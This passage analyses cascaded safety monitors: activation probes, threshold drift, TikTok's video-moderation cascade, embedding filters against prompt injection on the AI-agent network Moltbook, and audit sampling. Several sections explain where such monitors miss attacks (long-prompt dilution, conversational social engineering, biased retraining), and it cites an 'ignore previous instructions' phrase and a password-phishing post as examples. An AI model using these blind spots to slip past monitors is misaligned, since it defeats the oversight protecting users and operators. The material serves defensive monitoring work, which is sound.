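McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that different pooling methods worked best. Their probes read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to flag conversations where the model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the researchers removed those whose label could be guessed from single words such as "trivial". They tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical records, mental-health conversations and red-teaming prompts.

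Attention and mean pooling did well on these datasets, while taking the highest mean over 40-token windows did less well. A request for an exploit may take up one sentence of a long prompt, but what makes a conversation high-stakes is often spread throughout it. The best pooling method depends on what the probe is meant to detect, so Google's choice may not suit another operator's probe.

The attention probe ranked conversations well, with an average AUROC (the chance that a random high-stakes conversation scores higher than a random low-stakes one) of over 0.95 on the development data. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe found only 43% of the high-stakes cases in the test data, while the best language model found 55%. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using probes as a first filter at false positive rates of 20% to 40%, where the probes find far more high-stakes cases. Since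 nearly all traffic is harmless, such a filter would cut the larger monitor's work by a factor of between 2.5 and 5, much less than Google's or Anthropic's cascades do.

In their own cascade, the researchers sent the conversations closest to the median probe score to a language model and averaged its score with the probe's. They used the median because the probe was poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.5 did not mark the point of greatest uncertainty. For a given amount of compute, the combination did better than the probe or the language model alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

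However, centring the band on the median only makes sense because half of each test set was high-stakes. If 1% of real traffic were high-stakes, nearly all the conversations around the median would be obviously harmless, and the band would have to be near the 99th percentile. The researchers also removed ambiguous conversations from the test sets, which made the task easier than it would be in real use.

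Adding as few as 32 real labelled conversations from the target dataset noticeably improved the probes, and with more they outperformed the best prompted language model. The synthetic data was still useful alongside 256 real examples.

### Bad rankings and misplaced thresholds

A detector can do worse on new inputs for two reasons. It may score attacks above harmless items less reliably, or it may rank them as well as before but with all the scores shifted, so that the old threshold now gives the wrong error rates.

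Long prompts can cause either fault. Kramár and colleagues repeated their comparison with a fifth of the weight on missed attacks, which favours higher thresholds. A probe trained with attention pooling but run with MultiMax pooling then flagged 3.8% of the harmless long prompts instead of 44.0%, and missed 2.2% of the long attacks instead of none. The probe evidently ranked long prompts well, and most of its false alarms came from a threshold tuned on short ones. But its misses on short attacks rose from 8% to 24%, so an operator would want a separate threshold for long prompts. The new weights may also have changed which of 100 training runs the researchers picked. With mean pooling, a separate threshold would probably not help, because ordinary differences between codebases would obscure a difference of a thousandth.

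In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how well thresholds transfer between datasets for four detectors that use a model's internal signals and a simpler one that looks for improbable text. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat and WildChat. The results below are for a linear probe on four chat models, with detection averaged over twelve families of jailbreak.

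| Protected model | ToxicChat flagged, Dolly threshold | WildChat flagged, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The false positive rate was between 2.5 and 5 times the intended 5%. With a sample of 200 prompts, chance would explain rates only up to about 9%. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% target. Thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts transferred better to the other, though not exactly. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the threshold on ToxicChat, the false positive rate returned to about 5%, but the probe's detection rate fell by 20 to 36 percentage points. The high detection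 rates in the third column had depended on flagging too many harmless prompts.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, set thresholds on 149 validation prompts and used them unchanged on three outside test sets. Half the prompts in the largest set were attacks. On that set, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model had a higher AUROC than a simpler classifier based on sentence embeddings (0.84 against 0.80) but lower accuracy (68% against 72%). If the scores for attacks and harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width, the best thresholds would give accuracies of about 76% for RoBERTa and 73% for the simpler classifier. By that rough estimate, RoBERTa lost eight points of accuracy to a misplaced threshold, and the simpler classifier lost almost none.

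RoBERTa also ranked prompts less accurately than it did on data like its training data, where its AUROC was 0.98. Even with the threshold reset on each test set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, its recall fell from 55% to 10%. LLM Guard's prompt-injection scanner, a released detector, did even worse on another test set, where the harmless prompts contain suspicious words such as "ignore". Akinrele and Gowda found that it caught 0.3% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, and changing the threshold to catch more would cause many more false alarms.

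### Effects on escalation load and misses

If a threshold meant to escalate 5% of traffic escalates 12% to 20%, as the linear probe's did on ToxicChat, a suspicion cascade whose probe needs very little compute will use 2.5 to 4 times as much compute overall. Recall doesn't fall as long as the second stage can handle the extra traffic. In a deferral cascade, the same upward shift in scores can also push harmless prompts past the upper threshold, where the system blocks them without sending them to the second stage.

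Long prompts make the extra load worse because they take the most computation to escalate. Suppose that one harmless prompt in a thousand has 900,000 tokens and the others have 1,000. The linear probe that keeps the highest moving average flags 13.6% of the long ones and 1.0% of the short ones. Long prompts would then make up about 1% of the escalated prompts but 92% of the tokens the second stage has to process.

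A downward shift in scores is harder to notice, because costs fall even as the probe misses more attacks. The attention probe that missed 87.9% of long attacks flagged no harmless long prompts, so it would have looked excellent to someone watching only costs and complaints.

An operator can bring the escalation rate back to its target without any labels. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the score that 5% of last week's prompts exceeded is a good threshold for escalating about 5% of this week's. This keeps the cost steady but doesn't guarantee recall, which can change sharply with a small change in the threshold. One of the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored examples. On Llama-2, it caught 11% of the attacks in one family, SAA, at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of them at a threshold that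 flagged 7.6%. The SAA prompts share a template, so their scores are probably clustered just below the first threshold. In a cascade, switching to the second threshold would increase the second stage's cost by about 40% and raise the first stage's recall on SAA from 11% to 100%.

If a probe ranks prompts badly, the operator has to accept either more missed attacks or many more escalations. The linear probe on Llama-3 had an AUROC of 0.586 on SAA and caught none of the attacks at a false positive rate of about 5%, so none would have reached a second stage. If the attacks' scores are bunched together here too, the operator would have to escalate the roughly 41% of harmless prompts that score higher in order to catch them.

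Adding examples of the missed attack can improve the ranking, but it may make other attacks harder to detect. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 1,600 stored examples with prompts resembling SAA and reset the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

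## Filtering video uploads and AI agents' posts at high volume

TikTok's cascade for video uploads begins, like MTK, by comparing each new item with stored examples. A filter that researchers tested on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, does the same. Both use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes for videos or texts so that similar items get similar lists. Comparing two embeddings takes little compute, so the method is useful when there is too much material for a large model to process.

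### TikTok's router and ranker

The first stage in *Filter-And-Refine*, the router, keeps a bank of "seed videos" that represent high-risk content. It forwards uploads that are similar enough to a seed and clears the rest. TikTok's researchers choose some seeds with clustering algorithms, and annotators pick others by hand. The router needs no labelled training data, and moderators can respond to a new kind of harmful video by adding a few examples to the bank. Until they do, the router will probably clear such videos, because they resemble nothing in the bank.

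The second stage, the ranker, is built on LLaVA, an open model that answers written questions about images. Its language component, Mistral-7B, has about 7 billion parameters. A model like this normally writes sentences, and an operator can't set a threshold on a sentence. The researchers therefore trained it to answer yes or no in a single token and turned its raw scores for the two answers, $\ell_Y$ and $\ell_N$, into a probability:

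$$p_Y = \frac{e^{\ell_Y}}{e^{\ell_Y} + e^{\ell_N}}$$

Raw scores of 2 for yes and −1 for no give a 95% probability of yes. Answering immediately probably helps, since writing out the reasoning first can push nearly all the probabilities to zero or one. Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter guard model from the French company Mistral, calculates its probabilities the same way, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*. Operators write their own yes-or-no question, so the model has to apply rules that weren't in its training data. Mistral trained it on 54.1 million examples.

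TikTok's ranker only has to learn TikTok's rules, and it needed 300,000 examples. A third were general questions about images, a third were video captions that pointed out possible violations, and a third were moderation decisions on videos the router had forwarded. The researchers say the ranker needed 2% of the human-annotated data their traditional classifier used. If the 2% refers to the 100,000 moderation decisions, the older classifier needed about 5 million.

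They tested the models on 50,000 videos sampled at random from the router's output and labelled by annotators. PR-AUC in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision as the threshold drops. The F1 column gives each model's score at the threshold that worked best for it on the test data.

| Model | PR-AUC | AUROC | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional classifier | 30.8% | 65.3% | 36.8% |
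| LLaVA, no further training | 23.2% | 58.6% | 31.3% |
| LLaVA, trained on captions | 28.9% | 65.9% | 36.7% |
| LLaVA, moderation data added in a second phase | 68.1% | 87.5% | 61.0% |
| LLaVA, all data mixed | 68.7% | 87.7% | 61.3% |

The traditional classifier did about as well as a LLaVA model that had seen captions but no moderation decisions. That looks terrible for a classifier trained on so much data, but the router had already removed the easy videos, and any model's AUROC will look worse on what is left. The gain from the moderation data is large on every measure. (The paper reports a 66.5% improvement in F1 over the traditional classifier, which is relative, and a 45.55% improvement in PR-AUC over the untrained LLaVA, which is in percentage points.)

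Mixing all the data gave slightly better results than training in two phases, and each took about 20 hours on eight A100 GPUs. The two-phase version is easier to maintain because a rule change requires repeating only the second phase, which takes about 10.5 hours. Asking the model separately about the specific issue and the overall verdict worked better than the other prompts. Combining the two answers added at most 0.1 points of PR-AUC.

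### What the live test measured

TikTok then ran the cascade on real uploads in an A/B test covering 12 kinds of violation. The router removed 97.5% of the traffic, leaving 2.5% for the ranker. The paper puts the cascade's compute at 1.5% of what running the ranker on everything would take. But running the ranker on 2.5% of videos should take about 2.5% of that compute, even if the router used none. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which might come from measuring the two figures on different traffic.

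The system acted automatically on 41% more videos on average, with gains of 22% to 66% for individual issues, and its precision rose by 19%. If both figures compare the new system with the old one on similar traffic, the new system correctly acted on at least 68% more violating videos (1.41 × 1.19), and the increase is larger if the 19% means percentage points. The old system would then have caught at most about 59% of violations, because a 68% increase from a higher share would exceed 100%.

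That still leaves a wide range for the new system. Its recall might have risen from 20% to 34%, or from 50% to 84%, and we can't tell which from precision. Precision is measured only on flagged videos, so a video that the router clears doesn't affect it. Precision can even improve as recall falls. If uploaders of one hard-to-judge kind of violation changed their style so that their videos no longer resembled the seeds, the ranker would have fewer difficult videos to decide, and its precision would probably rise. The number of actions would fall, but it would also fall if people uploaded fewer violations.

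The offline test has the same gap. A test set drawn from the router's output is right for measuring the ranker's recall on escalated items ($r_2$ in the recall formula), but it can't measure the router's own recall ($r_1$). *Filter-And-Refine* says that the router keeps recall high and acknowledges a risk of missed violations, but gives no figure for either.

The published results do allow a rough limit. A classifier that flags everything has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share of harmful items, $\pi$, so its F1 is

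$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1 + \pi}$$

A threshold can always be set low enough to flag everything, so a model's best F1 can't be lower than the F1 from flagging everything. The untrained LLaVA's best F1 was 31.3%, which means that $\pi$ was at most 18.6%. If the test videos are typical of what the live router passes on, the violations that reach the ranker make up at most 0.46% of all uploads (18.6% of the 2.5% passed on). The router's recall could then be as high as 93% if 0.5% of uploads break the rules, but at most 23% if 2% do.

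### Embedding filters on Moltbook

AI agents write the posts on Moltbook, and other agents read them. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can manage its owner's finances and make purchases (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #68*). A malicious post can therefore do damage without any person reading it. Meta bought the network in March 2026, and by October it reported 2.92 million registered agents (Exame, *Quem decide o que a IA publica?*, 2026).

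One way to screen so many posts is to search for telltale phrases. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) used pattern matching to identify attacks in an archive of 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from Moltbook's first nine days. Social engineering, or manipulating the reader into doing something harmful, made up 31.9% of the attacks found, and prompt injection made up 3.7%. Pattern matching finds only attacks that use the expected wording, so the real proportions may be quite different.

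A 2026 study in the journal *AI* used embeddings instead, on a collection of 787,226 Moltbook messages. Its filter scores a message by its distance from two sets of reference examples, one malicious and one benign, where TikTok's router has only harmful seeds. In its simplest form, such a score is

$$s(x) = \max_{m \in M} \cos(x, m) - \max_{b \in B} \cos(x, b)$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, $M$ is the malicious set and $B$ is the benign one. Suppose a post asks other agents to send over their passwords for a "backup". Its similarity might be 0.82 to the nearest malicious example and 0.70 to the nearest benign one, for a score of +0.12. A post warning about the same scam might get 0.80 and 0.78, for a score of +0.02. Both posts look suspicious if the filter compares them only with malicious examples, and the benign set is what separates them.

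Long messages cause the dilution that Kramár and colleagues saw with long prompts, because one embedding has to represent the whole message. Suppose a message has twenty passages, one of them an attack, and its embedding is roughly the average of theirs. If the harmless passages' embeddings all point in one direction and the attack's is perpendicular to them, the whole message has a similarity of only about 0.05 to the attack. The study therefore split long messages into pieces, so that an attack could stand out in its own piece.

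Splitting a message into pieces raises the chance of a false alarm, as does taking a prompt's highest token score. If a harmless piece crosses the threshold 2% of the time, and one crossing escalates the whole message, a harmless message of twenty pieces goes to the larger model 33% of the time.

The researchers tried three embedding models. Filtering saved between about half and nearly two-thirds of the large model's work. Labelling examples to set up and test a filter also takes calls to the large model, and *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (2026) includes them in its general formula for the cost of such systems:

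$$C = T_{\text{proxy}} + (n_{\text{tr}} + n_{\text{ca}} + n_{\text{cas}}) \, t_{\text{LLM}}$$

$T_{\text{proxy}}$ is the time spent training and running the filter, and $t_{\text{LLM}}$ is the time per call to the large model. The three counts are the items labelled for training, the items labelled for choosing a threshold, and the items escalated. In the Moltbook study, GPT-5.5 labelled 9,971 messages, or 1.3% of the collection. Even at the lower saving, about 390,000 messages would not need to go to the large model, so the time spent labelling hardly matters.

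A saving of half to two-thirds is much smaller than TikTok's 97.5%, and the subject matter may partly explain the difference. *Agents in the Wild* found that 28.7% of content touched on safety-related themes, a broad category that includes security, AI alignment and machine consciousness. Agents discussing how to defend against an attack use much the same vocabulary as the attack. *CascadeFilter* (2026), which studies how to select documents that meet a condition written in ordinary language, warns that embedding similarity is unreliable for judgments of meaning, such as whether an article supports a claim. Deciding whether a post is a scam or describes one requires the same kind of judgment.

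An embedding filter probably does best on attacks with distinctive content, such as a command to ignore previous instructions, and worst on attacks that read like ordinary conversation, as much social engineering does. A friendly offer to help another agent tidy up its account settings may be closer to the benign examples than to any malicious one, and a threshold low enough to escalate it would also escalate a lot of harmless chat.

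The reference examples also become outdated. Exame compared posts from Moltbook's viral phase with posts from June to September 2026. Mentions of "crustafarianism", a lobster-themed religion popular among the early agents, fell from 16.7% of posts to 0.7%, while posts about security and permissions rose from 6.8% to 13.8%. Benign examples drawn from the first few weeks would cover the religion well but security poorly, so the same threshold would probably escalate more harmless posts now. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the recent posts, up from 6%, so the load on the second stage could also jump if one prolific agent switched topics.

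### GPT-5.5 as the standard of truth

The Moltbook study has labels that don't depend on the filter's decision, so it can measure the filter's recall, which *Filter-And-Refine* does not do. But those labels come from GPT-5.5, and the study treats them as correct. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* makes the same simplification. *CascadeFilter* also uses GPT-5.5's answers to run its cascade, but it reports accuracy against separate true labels and accounts for the model's errors.

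This can matter a lot. Suppose GPT-5.5 recognises 80 of the 100 harmful messages in a sample, misses the other 20, and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones. Suppose also that the filter escalates 76 of the 80 that GPT-5.5 recognised, 8 of the 20 it missed, and 14 of the 20 harmless ones it flagged.

- Against GPT-5.5's labels, the filter's recall is 90%, since it escalated 90 of the 100 messages that GPT-5.5 flagged.
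- Against the truth, the filter's recall is 84%.
- If GPT-5.5 is also the second stage, the cascade catches 76% of the harmful messages.

GPT-5.5 would have caught only 80% of harmful messages by reading everything, so adding the filter lets through four more of every hundred. GPT-5.5's labels are a reasonable standard for measuring what an operator would lose by adding a filter in front of it, because a message it would have cleared anyway is no loss. They are a poor standard for measuring how much harm gets through, and they can't show whether some kind of attack gets past both the filter and the model.

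The sample size also limits the precision of the results, particularly for individual types of attack. If 5% of the 9,971 messages were malicious, that would be about 500 messages, enough to estimate an overall recall of 95% to within about two points. For a type of attack with only 20 examples, catching 19 is consistent with a true recall anywhere from 75% to almost 100%.

*SkillGate* (2026) tests a two-stage filter on labelled skill files, which give coding agents instructions for particular tasks. The first stage searches each file for suspicious patterns and sends excerpts around any match to a language model. The pattern search alone caught 135 of 150 malicious files but wrongly flagged 406 harmless ones, 27.1% of all harmless files. Adding the language model cut the false positive rate to 1.13%, but it also cut recall from 90% to 76.9%. The language model therefore caught about 85%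 of the malicious files it received, and it missed more malicious files than the pattern search did.

The researchers also had the language model read every file in full, without the filter. Its recall was 80.4%, only 3.5 points higher than the cascade's, even though the filter had missed 10% of the malicious files. The language model would evidently have missed some of those files too. Some of the 3.5-point difference also came from using excerpts in the cascade, since malicious text can lie outside them. The filter's misses therefore lowered the cascade's recall less than the 10% figure would suggest, though they would lower it more with a better second stage.

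### Sampling what the filter clears

A platform that has no labels for its cleared items can get some by checking a random sample. Suppose TikTok receives 100 million uploads, 0.5% of them violations, and its router catches 90% of the violations (both percentages are invented). The router clears 97.5 million videos, of which 50,000, or about one in 1,950, break the rules. If annotators checked 50,000 cleared videos, as many as TikTok used in its offline test, they would find about 26 violations. The true number of misses would then probably be between 33,000 and 74,000, which puts the router's recall between 86% and 93%. That is precise enough to detect a serious failure, and the violations found could also serve as training data.

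If annotators checked a smaller sample of 10,000 cleared videos and found nothing wrong, the miss rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, which is 29,000 videos out of 97.5 million.

Annotators find more violations for the same effort if they check more of the items just below the threshold. To get an unbiased total, the operator then has to weight each violation by how rarely it samples such items. If annotators check one in 100 of the items near the threshold and one in 10,000 of the rest, a violation from the first group counts as 100 and one from the second as 10,000. The estimate will then vary widely depending on whether they happen to find one violation or two among the low-scoring items. The operator still needs to sample those items, because they include the violations that the classifier confidently missed.

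The annotators, or the model that replaces them, must also judge the sampled items without relying on the filter's score. Otherwise they may miss the same violations as the filter.

### Dividing decisions among models

On 6 October 2026, ROOST, a non-profit that provides open-source safety tools, and Musubi, which makes moderation models, published a guide, *Choosing and Routing Open Safety Models*. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026), which announced the guide, lists four questions for choosing a model: how accurate it is on the platform's own policy, what it costs at the platform's scale, how fast it is, and how easily the operator can adjust it when the policy changes. The second part of the guide, on routing, helps an operator decide which items to send to a larger model, where to set the thresholds, and whether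 one model would work better than two.

TikTok's router takes little compute and is easy to adjust by changing its seeds, but it can't take a written policy as input. gpt-oss-safeguard does, and OpenAI suggests it for cases where explained, high-quality labels matter more than speed. Platforms have long used fixed classifiers for live chat, where waiting several seconds for a decision on each message would be too slow.

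Musubi's PolicyLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, is meant to fill that gap. It reads the operator's policy and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories in one pass, without generating text. The guide pairs it with other open models, including a classifier from the game platform Roblox that looks for personal information. Ponak and colleagues describe PolicyLM as fast enough for live chat. Their announcement gives no accuracy figures for it, and they encourage platforms to test models on their own policies and content.

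Whether a second model is worth adding depends partly on the price of the first. By the cost formula, a cascade is cheaper than running the large model on everything only if

$$e < 1 - \frac{c_1}{c_2}$$

where $e$ is the share escalated and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs per item. An embedding filter costs almost nothing, so it saves money even when it escalates half the messages, as on Moltbook. If cost is proportional to parameters, a 1.7-billion-parameter first stage in front of an 8-billion-parameter model breaks even at about 79%. At half, it would cut the bill by only 29%, and an operator might reasonably prefer to run one of the two models on everything. A single model still misses things, but it gives every item a score based on a full reading, and there is no separate pile of cleared items that only the filter has seen.

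## Training the small model on the large model's labels

The larger model labels every item escalated to it, and the operator can train the smaller model on these labels. Suppose a chat platform's small classifier gives an uncertain score to the message "wait till you see who's at your door", and the larger language model labels it a threat. The platform stores the message with its label and, after collecting a few thousand such examples, retrains the small classifier, which may then detect veiled threats without escalation. Retraining changes the classifier's scores, so the platform also has to reset its thresholds. If the classifier has improved, the platform can escalate fewer messages at the same error rate, and it repeats the process with those it still escalates.

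Anthropic also trained its probe on a larger model's scores, which apparently worked no better than hard labels. But a language model had written those training examples to fit known categories, whereas the examples in a retraining loop come from real traffic and often have no label except the larger model's.

### Online Cascade Learning

Nie, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Online Cascade Learning for Efficient Inference over Streams*, gave an early full account of the loop. Their cascade has three models: logistic regression, which is a simple statistical classifier, BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters, and GPT-3.5 Turbo. It starts without any labelled data and handles each message as follows:

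1. With some probability β, the message goes straight to GPT-3.5.
2. Otherwise, logistic regression classifies it, and a deferral function decides whether to accept the answer or pass the message to BERT, where the same thing happens again.
3. If the message reaches GPT-3.5, that model's answer is final and joins the training data.
4. The algorithm updates the two small models and their deferral functions, lowers β, and takes the next message.

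At first nearly everything goes to GPT-3.5. The small models take over as they learn to imitate it. The algorithm tries to minimise a total cost, to which each model in the chain contributes

$$\text{cost} = \begin{cases} \text{prediction loss} & \text{if the model answers} \\ \mu \, c_{i+1} & \text{if it defers to the next model} \end{cases}$$

where $c_{i+1}$ is the price of the next model and $\mu$ is a setting that the operator raises to save money. The prediction loss treats GPT-3.5's answers as correct. With only two models, this leads back to Chow's rule, with $\mu c$ as the cost of declining to answer.

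The deferral function is a very small neural network, like the learned rule in Jitkrittum and colleagues' image experiments. Unlike that rule, it predicts whether a model's answer will differ from GPT-3.5's. If a difference is more likely than not, the message goes to the next model in the cascade. The function keeps learning along with the models, so the operator doesn't have to reset a confidence threshold after each update. But it can learn only from messages that reached GPT-3.5, because the others have no GPT-3.5 answer to compare with.

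Nie and colleagues tested the cascade on four tasks, and measured accuracy against the datasets' own labels.

| Task | Items in the stream | Limit on GPT-3.5 calls | Cascade accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 12,500 | 3,800 (30%) | 92.5% | 94.2% |
| Is a forum post hate speech? | about 5,350 | 600 (11%) | 82.7% | 83.3% |
| Which of seven emotions does a sentence express? | about 3,830 | 2,700 (70%) | 69.8% | 70.3% |
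| Is a factual claim true? | about 3,260 | 2,800 (86%) | 78.5% | 80.0% |

The savings depend on how much of the task a small model can learn. Hate speech often contains telltale words, and by the end of the stream of posts, logistic regression was handling 30% of them and BERT 60%. Checking factual claims takes knowledge that the small models don't have. On that task, logistic regression did little better than guessing, and most claims still went to GPT-3.5.

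On hate speech, the cascade's recall was also close to GPT-3.5's, at 82.4% against 83.3%. When Llama 2 70B supplied the labels, with the same limit of 600 calls, the cascade's recall was only 63.1%, against 82.2% for Llama itself. This gap did not show in accuracy, where the cascade scored slightly higher than Llama, at 78.3% against 77.8%. Only about one post in nine was hate speech, so a classifier that flagged nothing would have been right 89% of the time.

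Nie and colleagues also prove that the cascade's average cost approaches that of the best fixed policy as the stream gets longer. The proof assumes convex loss functions, but BERT's loss function isn't convex. A fixed policy is also a weak baseline if attackers keep changing their methods.

To test the cascade on changing input, the researchers reordered the film reviews. Average accuracy fell by about half a point when the reviews arrived in order of length, and rose very slightly when the researchers held back all the comedy reviews until the last third of the stream. These results are reassuring about ordinary drift, but the test was mild, because people praise comedies in much the same words as other films and the reviews weren't written to fool a classifier. The averages also cover the whole stream, so they could hide a temporary drop. A 10-point fall in accuracy over the first 500 comedies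 would have lowered the average by only 0.4 points.

Later work has changed parts of the loop. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) avoids retraining. When the larger model solves a hard query, the system stores the strategy it used and adds it to the small model's prompt when a similar query arrives. This can take effect immediately, but the small model has to be a language model that can follow written advice, which rules out a probe or an embedding filter. *AutoRelAnnotator* (2026), a system that judges whether search adverts match what people searched for, supports retraining before tuning the thresholds. The paper reports that cascades of off-the-shelf models had levelled off at 68% to 72% accuracy on such specialised tasks, regardless of the routing method. Training each model on the task first raised accuracy to between 87% and 89%, and calibrated deferral was then used to cut the cost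 of running them.

### DoorDash's SafeChat

DoorDash, an American delivery company, screens the chat between customers and its couriers. Its first system, from 2022, relied mainly on keywords, according to Customer Experience Dive, a trade publication. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025), a post on DoorDash's engineering blog, describes two later designs. Bruna Pereira, the engineer who wrote the post, gave a talk with the same title in 2026. All the figures come from DoorDash, and no outsider has checked them.

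The first of these designs had three layers. A free moderation service, with its threshold set very low, cleared about 90% of messages. A fast language model checked the rest and sent 0.2% on to a slower, more precise model, which scored them from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content. If a customer's message scored at least 4 in two of the three categories, the delivery driver (Dasher) could cancel the order.

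After several months, DoorDash had about 10 million data points, which it used to train an internal classifier that replaced the first two layers. Pereira doesn't specify in the post which layer's verdicts served as labels. If the data points were ordinary messages, the free service alone would have labeled about nine million, and the precise model would have scored perhaps 20,000.

Pereira's talk describes the training data differently. The team began with ordinary messages and messages from abuse complaints. People rarely complain about mildly rude messages, so the classifier learned from extreme cases and gave almost binary scores. For the next round, the team used a moderation service to grade messages as safe, somewhat unsafe or very unsafe, and the scores became more gradual. The richer labels did seem to help here, although Pereira gives no measurements.

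The post and the talk also differ on how the finished system performs.

| | Post, October 2025 | Talk, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to the precise model | 0.2% | less than 10% |
| Internal classifier's response time | under 0.3 seconds for most messages | a target of under 0.1 seconds for 90% |
| Language model's response time | up to 3 seconds | 2 to 10 seconds on average |
| Fall in safety incidents | 50%, low and medium severity | roughly 50%, from verbal abuse |

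DoorDash handles more than 4 million messages a day, so the first row corresponds to anywhere from 8,000 to nearly 400,000 daily calls to the language model. The difference also matters for recall. Pereira says a small single-digit percentage of messages are unsafe. If it is 1%, a system that escalates 0.2% of messages can send at most a fifth of the unsafe ones to the language model. The two figures may refer to different periods or definitions of unsafe.

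Neither source gives a price. DoorDash pays for its own servers instead of paying per call, and it had trained the classifier nine times by the time of the talk. The fall in incidents comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control group. It also reflects everything DoorDash does with the scores, such as censoring swear words and letting people cancel orders, so it is weak evidence of the classifier's accuracy.

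One of those retrainings dealt with abbreviations. The internal classifier confidently cleared abusive messages that used them, so the language model, which might have understood them, never saw those messages. DoorDash found the problem through complaints and had to look for enough unsafe abbreviations to retrain the classifier. Complaints reveal such errors reasonably well when a victim reads the message, but someone who gets weapons instructions out of a chatbot won't report that the classifier failed.

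### Escalated items are not a random sample

Suppose people use an attack 10,000 times in a month. The first stage confidently clears 9,500 of the messages and escalates 500. The second stage labels the 500 correctly, and the operator retrains the first stage on them. This may fix the problem if the escalated messages resemble the cleared ones. But something led the first stage to escalate those 500, perhaps some familiar wording. The retrained model can get better at detecting that wording and still clear the messages that lack it.

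The operator would see nothing wrong in its own records, because the only known uses of the attack are those the first stage escalated. The first stage's measured recall on the attack is therefore 100%, although its true recall is 5%.

Assuming that the cleared messages are harmless and adding them to the training data would be worse. The model would then be retrained on 9,500 examples of the attack labeled harmless and 500 labeled harmful. *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (2022) describes a milder version of this problem. Its framework treats a video in which reviewers marked no violation as only a weak negative example, because they might not have watched every part.

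Operators need a random sample of cleared messages to measure recall, and they can also use it in the next round of training. A 1% audit would find about 95 of the 9,500, which would otherwise never have entered the loop.

Online Cascade Learning includes an audit of this kind in its first step, where each message skips the small models with probability β. One setting in the hate-speech experiments repeatedly multiplies β by 0.97. If this happens after every message, as in the published algorithm, the chance of a random check falls below one in a million after about 450 messages. From then on, the cascade learns only from what its small models defer, and they defer less as they get better at imitating GPT-3.5. An operator who expects new attacks should keep the audit rate constant.

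The 95 examples can take a lot of work to find. If the first stage clears 50 million messages a month, auditing 1% of them takes 500,000 calls to the second stage. A second stage that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would flag about 5,000 of them alongside the 95 attacks, so people would have to check the flagged messages before training on them. The audit also works poorly for rare attacks. If people had used the attack only 100 times and the first stage had cleared 95 of those messages, the audit would have a 38% chance of finding none.

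### Weighting by inverse sampling probability

Adding the audited messages to the escalated ones gives 595 known uses of the attack, 500 of which the first stage escalated. Recall calculated from these counts is 84%, still far above the true 5%. The calculation has to correct for the operator having labelled every escalated message but only one in 100 of the cleared ones.

As with the sample of TikTok's cleared videos, the correction is to weight each labelled item by $1/p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the operator would label it. An escalated message counts once and an audited one 100 times. The estimated number of attacks is then

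$$500 \times 1 + 95 \times 100 = 10{,}000$$

and the estimated recall is 500 out of 10,000, or 5%. The number of attacks found varies by chance, so the total would usually come out between about 8,000 and 12,000.

The same weights can go into the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \frac{1}{p_i} \, \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $N$ is the total number of messages, and $\ell$ is the penalty for the small model's prediction $f(x_i)$ when the label is $y_i$. On average, this weighted loss equals the loss over all traffic, including the messages without labels. But a single wrong label in the audit counts as much as 100 wrong labels on escalated messages. An operator may therefore prefer to cap the weights in training and use the full weights to measure recall and set thresholds.

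*Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (Liskowski, 2026) applies this weighting to a cascade that filters database records at Snowflake, a data company. The paper warns against collecting labels only in the uncertain band. If the first thresholds are wrong, the band is in the wrong place, and labels from inside it can't reveal the error. One of the paper's two algorithms, SUPG-IT, therefore samples from all the records in a batch, whatever their scores. The chance of drawing record $i$ is proportional to

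$$w_i = \eta \, \frac{\sqrt{A_i}}{\sum_j \sqrt{A_j}} + (1 - \eta) \, \frac{1}{m}$$

where $A_i$ is the small model's score, $m$ is the number of records in the batch, and $\eta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours records with high scores. The second gives every record the same minimum chance. Without it, a harmful message with a score of zero could never enter the sample.

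With $\eta = 0.5$ (a value chosen for illustration), half of the sampling is uniform, and no label can count for more than twice what it would in a purely random sample, which limits the effect of any one unusual record. After each batch, SUPG-IT uses the labels collected so far to reset both thresholds, but it doesn't retrain the small model. It weights the labels when it sets the lower threshold, which controls recall, but not when it sets the upper one, which controls precision.

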